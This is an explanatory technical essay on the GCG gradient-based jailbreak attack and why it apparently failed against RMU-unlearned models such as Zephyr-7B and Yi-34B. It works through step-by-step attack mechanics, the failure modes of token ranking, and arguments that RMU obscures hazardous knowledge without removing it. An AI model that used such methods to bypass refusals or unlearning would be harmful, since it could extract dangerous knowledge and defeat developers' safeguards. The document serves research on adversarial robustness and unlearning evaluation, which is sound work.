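# Why the GCG attack struggles against unlearned language models, and what its failure proves

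## How GCG uses gradients to choose tokens

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an attack that searches for a string of tokens which, placed next to a user's question, makes a language model give an answer it would otherwise withhold. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried it with two questions on Yi-34B, an open chat model, and got answers in fewer than 50 steps. They also tried it on a copy of the model from which they had tried to remove dangerous knowledge, and the attack was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps.

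GCG may fail because the knowledge is gone from the unlearned model, in which case no string of tokens could have brought it out. Or the knowledge may still be there, and the failure came from the search itself. To tell which, we need to understand what GCG does at each step and what it requires from the model it attacks.

### Tokens, gradients and unlearning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can handle. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, put a typical vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. The model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and these lists form the rows of a table called the embedding matrix.

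Looking up a token's row in that table gives the same result as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix. The one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the chosen token's place and a 0 everywhere else. As *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains, a lookup has no derivative but a multiplication does, and GCG depends on that derivative.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. The model keeps a running vector, the hidden state, for each token position, and each layer adds to it. A layer has two parts: attention moves information between positions, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately (Akar, 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*). The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks the next token from these probabilities,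 and repeats the process with the longer text.

A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from some aim, so lower is better. Its gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Computing the loss takes one run through the model (a forward pass), and computing the gradient takes another run in reverse (a backward pass). Developers train a model by using the gradient to adjust its weights, the numbers inside the model. GCG keeps the weights fixed and uses a gradient to change the text.

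GCG needs the model's weights to run a backward pass, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model itself and can compute anything inside it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran GCG alongside two attacks that they class as black-box. One appends new random tokens until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. The other, BEAST, builds a suffix token by token, keeping the most promising versions.

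Most safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves the knowledge in its weights, so an attack only has to get past the refusal. Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model and keep the rest, so that even a successful attack should find nothing to extract. It requires two sets of text, a forget set and a retain set. The forget set contains the knowledge to be removed. Li and colleagues built theirs from biology papers in the PubMed database and cybersecurity documents from the code-hosting site GitHub. The retain set contains text on which the model should stay as it was. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after finding that training on a retain set too close in subject to the forget set tended to restore the unwanted knowledge.

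WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a benchmark for measuring how well unlearning worked. Its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry cover precursors to hazardous knowledge and closely related topics, but leave out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, is used to check that the rest of the model still works. The ideal unlearned model scores about 25% on WMDP and as well as before on MMLU. But a model could get these scores when questioned in the ordinary way and still have much of the knowledge in its weights, which is why researchers are interested in attacking unlearned models.

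### One step of the attack

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG as a way to get past a model's refusals. The attacker leaves the user's question unchanged and adds a string after it, called an adversarial suffix. The suffix doesn't need to make sense to a reader, and usually doesn't. The same algorithm can also optimise an adversarial prefix, which is a string placed before the question.

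The search needs a loss, so the attacker has to choose a target output. Zou and colleagues chose an agreeable opening, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They found that a model that starts this way tends to continue with the content. The full forbidden answer would be a worse target, because a question has many acceptable answers, some more natural for the model than the one the attacker wrote, and a suffix tuned to one answer would be of no use for other questions. Aiming for the first word alone is riskier than aiming for the whole opening, because a suffix containing an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely.

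The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to this target reply:

L = −log p(target reply | question, suffix)

The model produces its reply one token at a time, so the probability of the whole target is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that product, so it is about 6.9 when the target has one chance in a thousand and about 0.7 when it has one chance in two.

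This loss doesn't measure whether the text after the opening is true or useful, which causes problems even on ordinary models. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes runs in which GCG got the model to produce the agreeable opening, but the model then refused. Other attacks in the same family produced replies that looked compliant but contained nothing harmful.

With the loss settled, one step of GCG goes as follows.

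1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current text. This gives the token gradient at each suffix position, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector there. It has one entry for every token in the vocabulary.
2. At each position, keep the *k* tokens with the most negative entries. They form the shortlist for that position.
3. Make *B* candidate suffixes. For each one, choose a position at random, choose a token at random from that position's shortlist, and swap it in.
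4. Run the model forwards on all *B* candidates and compute the exact loss of each.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss as the new suffix, and go back to the beginning.

In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues used a suffix of 20 tokens, a shortlist of *k* = 256, a sample of *B* = 512 and 500 steps. The shortlists therefore hold 5,120 possible swaps, and at each step the algorithm tries at most a tenth of them before choosing one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the suffix allows about two million single swaps. Ideally, the algorithm would try them all at every step, but that would take too much computation. Trying every possible suffix is also infeasible, since there are 10^125 of them with the 25-token budget that Pandya and colleagues consider.

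Step 5 of the published algorithm takes the best of the *B* candidates without comparing it with the current suffix. If every candidate is worse than the current suffix, the loss goes up. This hardly matters on an ordinary model, since 512 candidates will usually include an improvement.

Most of GCG's parts came from earlier methods. HotFlip (2017) used gradients to estimate the effect of swapping tokens, and AutoPrompt (2020) built a prompt search on that estimate. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, whereas GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. Zou and colleagues found that this change greatly improved results. With the same number of model runs per step, GCG got Vicuna-7B (an open chat model of the time) to output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was more resistant, the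 figures were 57% and 3%.

GCG can use any loss whose gradient with respect to the input can be computed. Akar kept the search but replaced the target reply with target hidden states, so the suffix had to reproduce a pattern inside the model.

GCG's progress also depends on how long it runs. Howe and colleagues, who mostly attacked models fine-tuned to classify text, found that the success rate rose smoothly with the amount of computation they used, even against models trained to withstand the attack. A report that GCG failed therefore always means that it failed with a limited amount of computation.

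### The estimate behind the shortlist

The weak point of the procedure is step 2, because it scores a hundred thousand tokens per position without trying any of them. It uses a first-order estimate, which takes the slope of the loss at the current token and treats it as constant all the way to the new token.

Write *e* for the embedding of the token now at some position, *e′* for the embedding of a possible replacement, and *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to *e*. Then

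L(*e′*) ≈ L(*e*) + *g* · (*e′* − *e*)

The last term, the score of the swap, is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A negative score means the swap should lower the loss. The token gradient's entry for the same replacement is *g* · *e′*, which differs from the score by *g* · *e*. Xu and colleagues show that this difference is the same for every candidate at a given position, so both quantities rank the candidates in the same order. One backward pass gives *g*, and one multiplication by the embedding matrix then ranks the whole vocabulary.

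As a toy example, suppose that each embedding has two numbers (real ones have thousands) and that the exact loss at a point (*x*, *y*) is 5 − 2*x* + *y* + ½*x*² + 2*y*², a formula made up for this example. The current token sits at (0, 0), where the loss is 5 and the gradient is (−2, 1), so a small step right lowers the loss and a small step up raises it. There are three candidates to replace the current token.

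| Candidate | Embedding | Score | Predicted loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | −2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | (1, −1) | −3 | 2 | 4.5 |

C ranks first because it is to the right of and below the current token, and the gradient predicts that moving in either direction will lower the loss. But the loss curves upwards, more steeply in the vertical direction, which cancels most of the predicted gain for C and much less of it for A. With a shortlist of two, GCG drops B, runs the model on A and C, and picks A. With a shortlist of one, it would have picked C without testing A. GCG uses the gradient to find candidates and the exact loss to choose between them, so a longer shortlist partly protects against errors in the ranking.

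Only the order of the scores matters for the shortlist, so a small gradient can rank tokens as well as a large one if it points the right way. If the gradient were a thousand times smaller, (−0.002, 0.001), the scores would be −0.002, 0.001 and −0.003, and C would still come first, with A second. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, rely on this when they rescale every gradient to the same length before ranking tokens.

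### Errors in the ranking on ordinary models

Swapping one token for another is a large move in embedding space, so the gradient at the original token may be a poor guide to the loss after the swap.

Xu and colleagues object that a distant token can beat a better-aligned near one on distance alone, because a swap's score improves with the length of the jump as well as with how closely the jump follows the downhill direction. If we add a candidate D at (4, 4) to the toy case, it scores −4, the best of all, even though it lies about 72 degrees away from the direction of steepest descent, while C is off by only 18 degrees. D's exact loss under the made-up formula is 41.

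Their revised ranking first keeps the *k* tokens whose direction best matches steepest descent, regardless of distance, then favors those with a large predicted drop. In the toy case, D would rank behind both C and A at the first stage. When they changed only this part of the attack, the success rate rose from 55% to 65% and the average number of iterations fell from 702 to 620. Because the new rule also samples candidates with unequal probabilities, they ran the old ranking with the same kind of sampling as a control. Its success rate stayed at 55%, which suggests the gain came from the new ranking.

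The old rule evidently makes the attack less effective, but it still worked more often than not. Changing the loss to also penalise the refusals a model tends to produce after the agreeable opening raised the success rate from 65% to 100%. That comparison is less clean, because the researchers also dropped a special template for the target reply. Still, the choice of loss seems to have mattered more on these models than the rule for ranking tokens.

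Cardoso and colleagues measured the quality of the ranking more directly on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They were comparing GCG with other methods of searching for prompts that strongly activate chosen directions in the model's hidden states. They wanted to learn what those directions represent, not to jailbreak the model. For 50 directions, they revisited saved GCG runs, generated new swaps at points along each run from a shortlist of 1,024 tokens, and recorded the gradient rank of every swap that improved the prompt.

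The improvements were spread almost evenly over the shortlist, whereas a good estimate would have concentrated them in the top ranks. The top ranks still held more than their share of the total gain, so the rare large improvements came disproportionately from those ranks. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the entire vocabulary, the better-ranked tokens also included more improvements. The gradient therefore seems useful for separating promising regions of the vocabulary from hopeless ones, but much less useful for ordering the tokens within a promising region.

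The gradient also ranked many useful replacements poorly. Among replacements sampled from the model's own predictions, many that it ranked low still reduced the loss, and those at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. All of these results are for a loss defined on hidden states, and the pattern could differ for a loss defined on a target reply. But it can hardly be specific to defended models, because this model had no added defenses.

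The same experiments suggest caution about relying on a single run. Cardoso and colleagues restarted GCG several times from identical prompts, varying only the random draws. The final activations typically spanned a range equal to a fifth of the direction's highest activation on real text. Some runs got stuck while others kept improving.

Ciosek and colleagues tested how much the attack loses when the gradient is less accurate. They trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from a hidden state in the middle of the model, which avoids the backward pass, but still evaluated candidates exactly. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the attack succeeded on 49.4% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B with exact gradients and 50.9% with predicted ones. The corresponding rates were 17.2% and 19.4% for Llama-2-7B, and 5.0% and 4.4% for Qwen3-4B. All these differences are within statistical noise.

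So GCG can work without an exact gradient. It is less clear from this experiment whether it needs even a rough one, because the only gradient-free comparison was a random suffix with no search, and nobody tested random candidates with exact selection. In their work on defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model processes), Pandya and colleagues compared searches with and without gradient guidance and found very similar average losses.

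GCG can work with a noisy ranking because it tests hundreds of token swaps at every step, and on an ordinary model a fair number of them help. If none of the sampled swaps is useful, the step fails even though GCG evaluates each one exactly. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles a model's hidden states on dangerous topics. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) attributes GCG's failure on RMU models to "uninformative gradient signals" at the stage where GCG shortlists swaps.

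## RMU and the 2024 test in which GCG failed

RMU is a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. Li and colleagues introduced RMU alongside the WMDP benchmark. Fine-tuning usually uses a loss on the text a model produces, but RMU's loss depends only on the hidden states at one layer, ℓ. Training pushes those hidden states far from their usual values when the text is about a hazardous topic, and keeps them close to their usual values for other text.

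### The two losses

The method uses two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, while the other stays frozen and supplies the original hidden states for comparison. Before training, the developers draw a vector of random numbers between 0 and 1 and rescale it to length 1. The resulting vector, *u*, stays the same throughout training. Multiplying it by a fixed number *c* gives the target *c*·*u*, an arbitrary point in the space of hidden states.

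The forget loss measures how far the hidden states on forget-set text are from that point:

L_forget = E[ (1/*n*) Σ ‖h_new(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² ]

Here h_new(*t*) is the hidden state for token *t* at layer ℓ in the copy being trained. The sum runs over the *n* tokens of a text, and E is the average over texts in the forget set. The squared double bars denote squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries.

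The retain loss has the same form, but its average runs over the retain set, and it compares each hidden state with the one in the frozen copy, h_old(*t*):

L_retain = E[ (1/*n*) Σ ‖h_new(*t*) − h_old(*t*)‖² ]

The full loss adds the two, with a weight α on the retain loss:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

In a made-up example with two-number hidden states, let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 6.5, so the target is (3.9, 5.2). Suppose two tokens in a forget-set text have hidden states (1, −1) and (−2, 0.5). Their squared distances from the target are about 46.9 and 56.9, so the forget loss, which is the average of the two, is about 51.9. If training moves both hidden states onto the target, the forget loss falls to zero and the later layers get identical inputs for two different tokens.

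If the same training also moves the hidden state of a retain-set token by 0.2, the squared distance is only 0.04, but with α = 1200 it adds 48 to the loss, almost as much as the whole forget loss at the start. A large α therefore heavily penalizes even slight damage to ordinary text. Without the retain loss, training could ruin the model by moving the hidden states of every text to *c*·*u*. The retain loss forces the trained layers to respond differently to hazardous and ordinary text.

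Li and colleagues found that they could compute the loss at layer ℓ alone and update only that layer and the two before it. Within those layers, they changed only the multi-layer perceptrons because they believed these hold the model's knowledge. To unlearn biosecurity and cybersecurity together, they alternated between the two subjects with each update.

The settings for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model and the usual test case for RMU, are ℓ = 7, *c* = 6.5 and α = 1200. Training therefore changes parts of layers 5, 6 and 7, and the other 29 of the 32 layers keep their original weights. Any knowledge in those weights remains after unlearning, whether or not the model can use it.

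*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* reports a test that held *c* at 6.5 and varied ℓ from the third layer to the last. RMU worked well up to about layer 10 and poorly after that. Hidden states in the early layers were shorter than *c*, and training stretched them towards it, while those in later layers were already longer and hardly changed. As a remedy, the paper proposes Adaptive RMU, which sets the target's length to a multiple of the hidden state's original length.

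### Effect on the benchmarks

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* reports that RMU, with the usual settings, lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 28.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, RMU removed about nine-tenths of the model's margin over guessing in biology. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%. Adaptive RMU lowered the biology score further, to 23.7%, but also reduced the MMLU score to 55.0%.

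Li and colleagues got similar results on Zephyr-7B and on two larger models. The table lists their settings and the percentage scores before and after unlearning.

| Model | ℓ | *c* | α | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1200 | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
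| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1600 | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Three older unlearning methods did much worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB lowered the biology score the most of the three, but only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. RMU's effect extended to questions outside the benchmark. Li and colleagues had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these was close to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

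RMU lowered overall MMLU accuracy only slightly, but it caused larger losses in subjects close to the hazardous material. On Yi-34B, accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, and on computer security from 84% to 46%, while college biology lost only about five points. Introductory virology is mostly harmless, so RMU evidently disrupts a whole topic and not just the dangerous facts within it. Li and colleagues point to their use of Wikitext as the retain set, which gives RMU little information about which related knowledge to keep.

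Li and colleagues counted the letter from A to D to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so these scores can't show whether the facts are gone from the model or still there but inaccessible.

### From CUT to RMU

The first version of the WMDP paper, from March 2024, describes a method called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), not RMU. CUT relied on a control vector, a direction in the space of hidden states that researchers use to steer a model's behaviour. The vector was supposed to make the model process hazardous topics as a novice would.

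Li and colleagues then ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a method to see what it contributes. They found that CUT worked by making the hidden states longer, and that the novice-like direction contributed nothing. A random direction with a target of the same length worked just as well, so they dropped the control vector and renamed the method RMU. In their account, later layers have difficulty processing such long hidden states. On Yi-34B, the hidden states on forget-set text grew sharply after about 200 training steps.

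CUT aimed to give the model the hidden states it would have if it didn't know the subject, whereas RMU gives it hidden states that correspond to no state of knowledge. The model's later layers then have to process those states.

GCG was tested against CUT in the paper's first version and against RMU in the later ones. Only the later versions can therefore be cited as evidence that GCG fails against RMU, though the two methods are close enough that similar results would not be surprising. The revision was also incomplete. According to captions in the RMU version, a search over settings and a fine-tuning test still used CUT and the original benchmark, which had 4,157 questions instead of the later 3,668.

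### The test on Yi-34B

For the GCG test, Li and colleagues took one question each from the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. They reworded both slightly so that the original Yi-34B would refuse to answer. They also removed the four answer options and let the model reply freely, because GCG requires a target of several tokens rather than a single letter. Each target was the opening of a direct answer, made mostly of words from the question. The adversarial suffix was 20 tokens long.

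GCG broke the original model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned copy still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU. Zou and colleagues used a fifth as many steps in their main experiments, so a shortage of steps is not an obvious explanation for the failure, although nobody knows whether a longer run would have worked.

Li and colleagues called the experiment qualitative. They judged it by reading the replies, and they published the final suffixes and replies but not the loss values during the search. Those values would have been useful because the two runs ended differently. In the cybersecurity run, the reply consisted of punctuation, single letters and a few stray words, with no trace of the target. In the biology run, the reply began with the first four words of the six-word target and then kept repeating itself. Those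 four words also appear in the question or the suffix, so the model may only have been copying them, but the search may also have made some progress before it stalled.

### How far the result goes

Two prompts are a very small sample. If GCG could break the unlearned model on half of all hazardous questions, two failures in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. Chance also affects each run because GCG picks its candidates at random. Cardoso and colleagues found that restarts from the same prompt can end with very different results.

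The comparison with the original model is also indirect, because the suffix had a different task there. It only had to overcome a refusal, since the hidden states that carry the answer were intact, whereas on the unlearned model it had to undo a disturbance at layer 15 that training had made as strong as possible. Success in 50 steps on the original model shows how weak the refusal was, but it can't be used to estimate how many steps the attack should take on the unlearned model if the knowledge is still there.

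The gibberish is poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. Someone who has never studied virology can still write a grammatical sentence about it, and a language model that lacks the facts should likewise produce fluent text that is wrong or vague. A reply that breaks down into repeated words suggests that the model can't process the topic at all. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* predicts that RMU alone will produce such nonsense, because the scrambled hidden states make the model less confident about every next token. So the replies may show only that the suffix failed to stop the scrambling.

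GCG was the paper's only search for adversarial text, and Li and colleagues ran it much as Zou and colleagues had against refusals. They didn't adapt it to RMU, for instance by changing the loss to account for what happens at layer 15. An attacker who knows how a defence works would try to adapt the attack to it, and later attacks designed for RMU recovered much of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

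Li and colleagues were mainly concerned with attackers who use a model through a company's API, which returns outputs without revealing the weights. Such an attacker couldn't run GCG on the unlearned model, so in this respect the test was harsher than the threat they had in mind. They made only a modest claim about the result, calling it "a signal towards the resilience of RMU". In the next paragraph they added that, because they changed only three layers, RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

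Later work relied more heavily on the test. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* states that RMU erases the unwanted knowledge and also keeps it from resurfacing under attack. It then cites the GCG result as implicit confirmation of its own explanation that the attack gets no useful gradient. But the attack's failure on two prompts is also consistent with the model having no such knowledge left, so it can't confirm that explanation over the alternative.

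### The linear probes

Li and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from a second line of evidence, linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that makes predictions from a model's hidden states using only weighted sums. It can detect information that a model holds internally but doesn't express in its answers. Li and colleagues trained probes at every layer of the unlearned models to pick the right option out of four, using half of the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions for training and the other half for testing.

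The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially", since a probe should have been able to detect answers that the model still contained but did not output.

The probe result counts against the possibility that the unlearned model works out the correct answer as before and suppresses it at the end. It is much weaker evidence that the weights have lost the facts. A probe reads only the hidden states produced as the model processes a question. If RMU scrambles those states at layer 7, the later layers receive scrambled input and may never use the facts stored in their weights. The probe would then find nothing at those layers, even if all the facts were still there.

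The probes on the earliest layers can't reveal much about unlearning either. In Zephyr-7B, RMU leaves everything before layer 5 unchanged, so the hidden states there are identical to the original model's. If a probe scores near chance at those layers, it can't be because RMU removed anything from them.

Li and colleagues also report a test that RMU's predecessor failed. They applied it to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, and then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set. Its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. They present this as a limit of RMU, though the experiment is one of two that still used the predecessor. The recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived, because the model could have relearned it from the fine-tuning texts, which covered the same material. Li and colleagues considered such attacks outside their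 threat model, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers.

A co-author of the paper later said, in an online discussion of RMU's weaknesses, that they had examined only probing and GCG for this threat model. The co-author was no longer sure whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal.

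## Why RMU leaves GCG without a useful gradient

If most of the facts are still in an RMU model's weights, missing knowledge can't fully explain why GCG failed in the 2024 test. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang Huu-Tien and three co-authors argue that GCG fails because RMU scrambles the hidden states, which destroys the information in the token gradient and leads GCG to try the wrong tokens. They may well be right about the outcome, but their derivation has gaps, and two other features of RMU could also have stopped the attack.

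### From scrambled hidden states to a zero gradient

We can treat the model as two parts joined at layer ℓ, where RMU acts. The early part turns the text into hidden states, and the later part, *g*, turns those hidden states into predictions. The attacker computes a loss, *J*, from the predictions, so the text can affect *J* only through the hidden states at layer ℓ.

Huu-Tien and colleagues assume that unlearning has worked well, so that every token *t* in a forget-set text has the hidden state

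h(*t*) = *c*·*u* + ε

Here *c*·*u* is the random target from RMU's forget loss, and ε is a small error, treated as random noise with an average of zero.

With hidden states of this form, *J* is approximately *J*(*g*(*c*·*u* + ε)). The target *c*·*u* is the same for every text. If ε were zero, *J* would therefore be the same whichever token GCG put into its string, and the token gradient would be zero. Since ε shrinks as unlearning becomes more accurate, Huu-Tien and colleagues conclude that the gradient is close to zero for every token, so GCG can't find good replacements.

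### Lower maximum logits

The same assumption leads to a prediction about the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Huu-Tien and colleagues approximate the later layers near *c*·*u* by a linear function. A linear function of normally distributed noise is also normally distributed, so the logits should scatter in a bell curve around the values that *c*·*u* alone would produce. The scatter is wider when the noise is larger or when the later layers respond to it more strongly. Huu-Tien and colleagues concede that these layers are too nonlinear for a complete analysis, but they expected the randomness to show up as low confidence.

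To test this, the researchers gave 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity to Zephyr-7B and to its RMU version. Each model generated 30 tokens per question, always choosing the most likely token, and they recorded the highest logit at each step. The original model's maximum logits covered a wide range, while the RMU model's clustered at lower values in a rough bell curve.

The result fits the prediction and the gibberish that RMU models write. It is weaker evidence of low confidence than it may seem, because probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Two tokens with logits of 10 and 8 have the same relative probabilities as two with logits of 5 and 3. A lower maximum logit means lower confidence only if the other logits fell by less.

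Low confidence also wouldn't explain a vanishing gradient. The derivative of GCG's loss with respect to the target token's logit is *p* − 1, where *p* is the target's probability. If *p* is 0.001, the derivative is −0.999, close to its largest possible magnitude, and it approaches zero only as *p* approaches 1. The backward pass therefore starts with a strong gradient when the model gives the target a low probability. If the gradient at the input tokens is small, it must have shrunk on its way back through the layers.

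### A small error can have a large slope

By the chain rule, the token gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the hidden state times the slope of the hidden state with respect to the one-hot vector. Since *c*·*u* is constant, the second slope is the slope of ε. The derivation therefore requires ε to change very little when the input changes, and a small ε doesn't guarantee that. For example, 0.01·sin(1000*x*) never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10.

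RMU's forget loss penalises the size of ε but not its slope. Training also uses only whole tokens, whereas the token gradient describes how the model responds when one token is blended slightly with another. Treating ε as random noise hides this problem. A real model always computes the same hidden states for a given text, so ε is a function of the text, and the attacker's gradient depends on how that function changes.

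The assumption does support a different conclusion, that a token swap will hardly change the loss if the later layers respond smoothly. If a hidden state lies within a distance *r* of *c*·*u* both before and after the swap, it can't have moved by more than 2*r*. This concerns the exact loss of whole-token swaps, which GCG computes in its forward passes, and it holds whether the gradient is large or small.

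The errors may not be that small in practice, though. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared the hidden states of different tokens after layer 7 of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, and found cosine similarities above 0.8 between the scrambled tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the tokens' errors are unrelated to each other and at right angles to *u*, a similarity of 0.8 corresponds to errors half as long as the target, since 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. Errors of nearly that size would therefore fit the measurement.

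Huu-Tien and colleagues measured the similarity between forget-set hidden states and *u*. The similarity rose with *c* and peaked at about 1 only for the larger values of *c* they tried. The assumption therefore seems to fit some RMU models better than others.

The later layers still respond to the remaining differences between tokens. Łucki and colleagues found that by layer 31 of the RMU model, the average similarity between tokens had dropped to about 0.3 and all the tokens had distinct hidden states again.

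### The attacker looks for text outside the assumption

The assumption is about texts from the forget set, but the attacker is looking for a string that makes the model process a hazardous question as if it were ordinary text. Somewhere between the two kinds of text, the hidden states must change from scrambled to normal, and their slope there must be large.

The derivation treats a question with an adversarial string attached as forget-set text, with hidden states near *c*·*u*. This assumes that no string can change how the model treats the question, although the attack is a search for such a string. At most, the derivation describes the start of the search, before the string has had any effect. It can't show that no effective string exists, and Łucki and colleagues later found strings that restored much of the lost accuracy.

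Huu-Tien and colleagues don't report a token gradient from an RMU model in either the main text or the appendix of their paper, though such measurements could have settled how far the argument holds. The closest they come is a test of noise sensitivity, in which they added a fixed noise vector to the hidden states at one layer and measured the relative change in the output of later layers. In the RMU version of Zephyr-7B, with the noise added at layer 7, the sensitivity of layer 8 was at a minimum.

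This suggests that the slope of the loss with respect to the hidden state may be small. Part of the effect could come from length alone, because models like Zephyr rescale each hidden state to a standard length before processing it, so the same noise makes less difference to a longer vector. But the test doesn't measure the slope of ε. It also measures the size of a response but not its direction, which determines the order of GCG's shortlist.

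### Vanishing gradients, uninformative gradients and flat losses

Huu-Tien and colleagues infer that the gradient is uninformative because it is "close to 0", but a vanishing gradient, one that is close to zero in size, can still be informative. The toy example with candidates A, B and C showed that shrinking the gradient leaves the shortlist unchanged. This also holds in a real model, unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero or rounding errors outweigh it.

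An uninformative gradient, whether large or small, doesn't predict which swaps lower the loss. Suppose noise of (0.003, −0.004) is added to the shrunken toy gradient, (−0.002, 0.001), so that GCG uses (0.001, −0.003). The scores become 0.001 for A, −0.003 for B and 0.004 for C, which changes the ranking from C, A, B to B, A, C. With a shortlist of one, GCG would choose B and raise the loss from 5 to 8. With a shortlist of two, it would also test A and pick it, because evaluating the exact loss corrects some of the ranking errors.

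A gradient can be correct for tiny changes to the input and still be useless for predicting the effect of swapping a whole token, so "noise" here need not mean randomness or faulty arithmetic.

When the loss is flat, it hardly changes whichever token GCG swaps in, so even a perfect ranking of candidate tokens would help little. GCG usually corrects a bad shortlist by using forward passes to compute each candidate's exact loss, but here those losses are nearly identical.

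| Condition | GCG's shortlist | Exact evaluation of candidates | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradient | Normal, unless rounding errors dominate | Works normally | Works, but usually more slowly than GCG |
| Uninformative gradient | No better than chance, and possibly worse | Works, but few candidates are useful | Does about as well as GCG, or better |
| Flat loss | No ranking helps | Candidates nearly tie | Fails |

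An attacker with the weights could tell these conditions apart with fairly little compute. The length of the gradient would show whether it had vanished. To check whether the gradient was informative, the attacker could test random token swaps and see whether the gradient ranked the helpful ones highly, as Cardoso and colleagues did on an undefended model. The spread of the exact losses over the same swaps would show whether the loss was flat. Huu-Tien and colleagues report none of these measurements.

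Taken literally, the derivation implies a flat loss, because if every hidden state sits at *c*·*u*, every token gives the same loss. Random search would then fail along with GCG. But the loss can't be flat everywhere, because some strings restore accuracy. It may still be flat around GCG's starting string.

### Noise that switches on at one word

Łucki and colleagues looked at where in a prompt the scrambling begins. They took one biology question in WMDP's multiple-choice format and compared the hidden states of all its tokens with one another at layers 7, 20 and 31, in the original Zephyr-7B and the RMU version.

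In the RMU model, the hidden states after layer 7 changed abruptly at the 23rd token, "vir", the first piece of the word "virulence". From there on, they closely resembled one another, except at a few tokens near the end that mark the chat format. The original model showed no such break. Łucki and colleagues compare the pattern to the Heaviside function, which is 0 up to some point and 1 beyond it. Once a hazardous token has appeared, every later token carries the noise.

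A step has no slope on either side of the jump, which would explain why the gradient gives so little help. Real networks are smooth, so a steep S-shaped curve is a better model than a perfect step. Suppose that the early layers compute a hazard score *z*, and that the share of noise in the hidden state is

*s* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

This formula is only an illustration; nobody has extracted such a score from an RMU model. The slope of the curve is *s*(1 − *s*). At *z* = 0, halfway up, the slope is 0.25. At *z* = 10, where the hidden state is almost pure noise, it is about 0.000045, roughly 5,500 times smaller. A token swap that lowers *z* from 10 to 9 helps the attack, but it raises the share of normal hidden state only from about 0.005% to 0.012%, so the loss would barely change.

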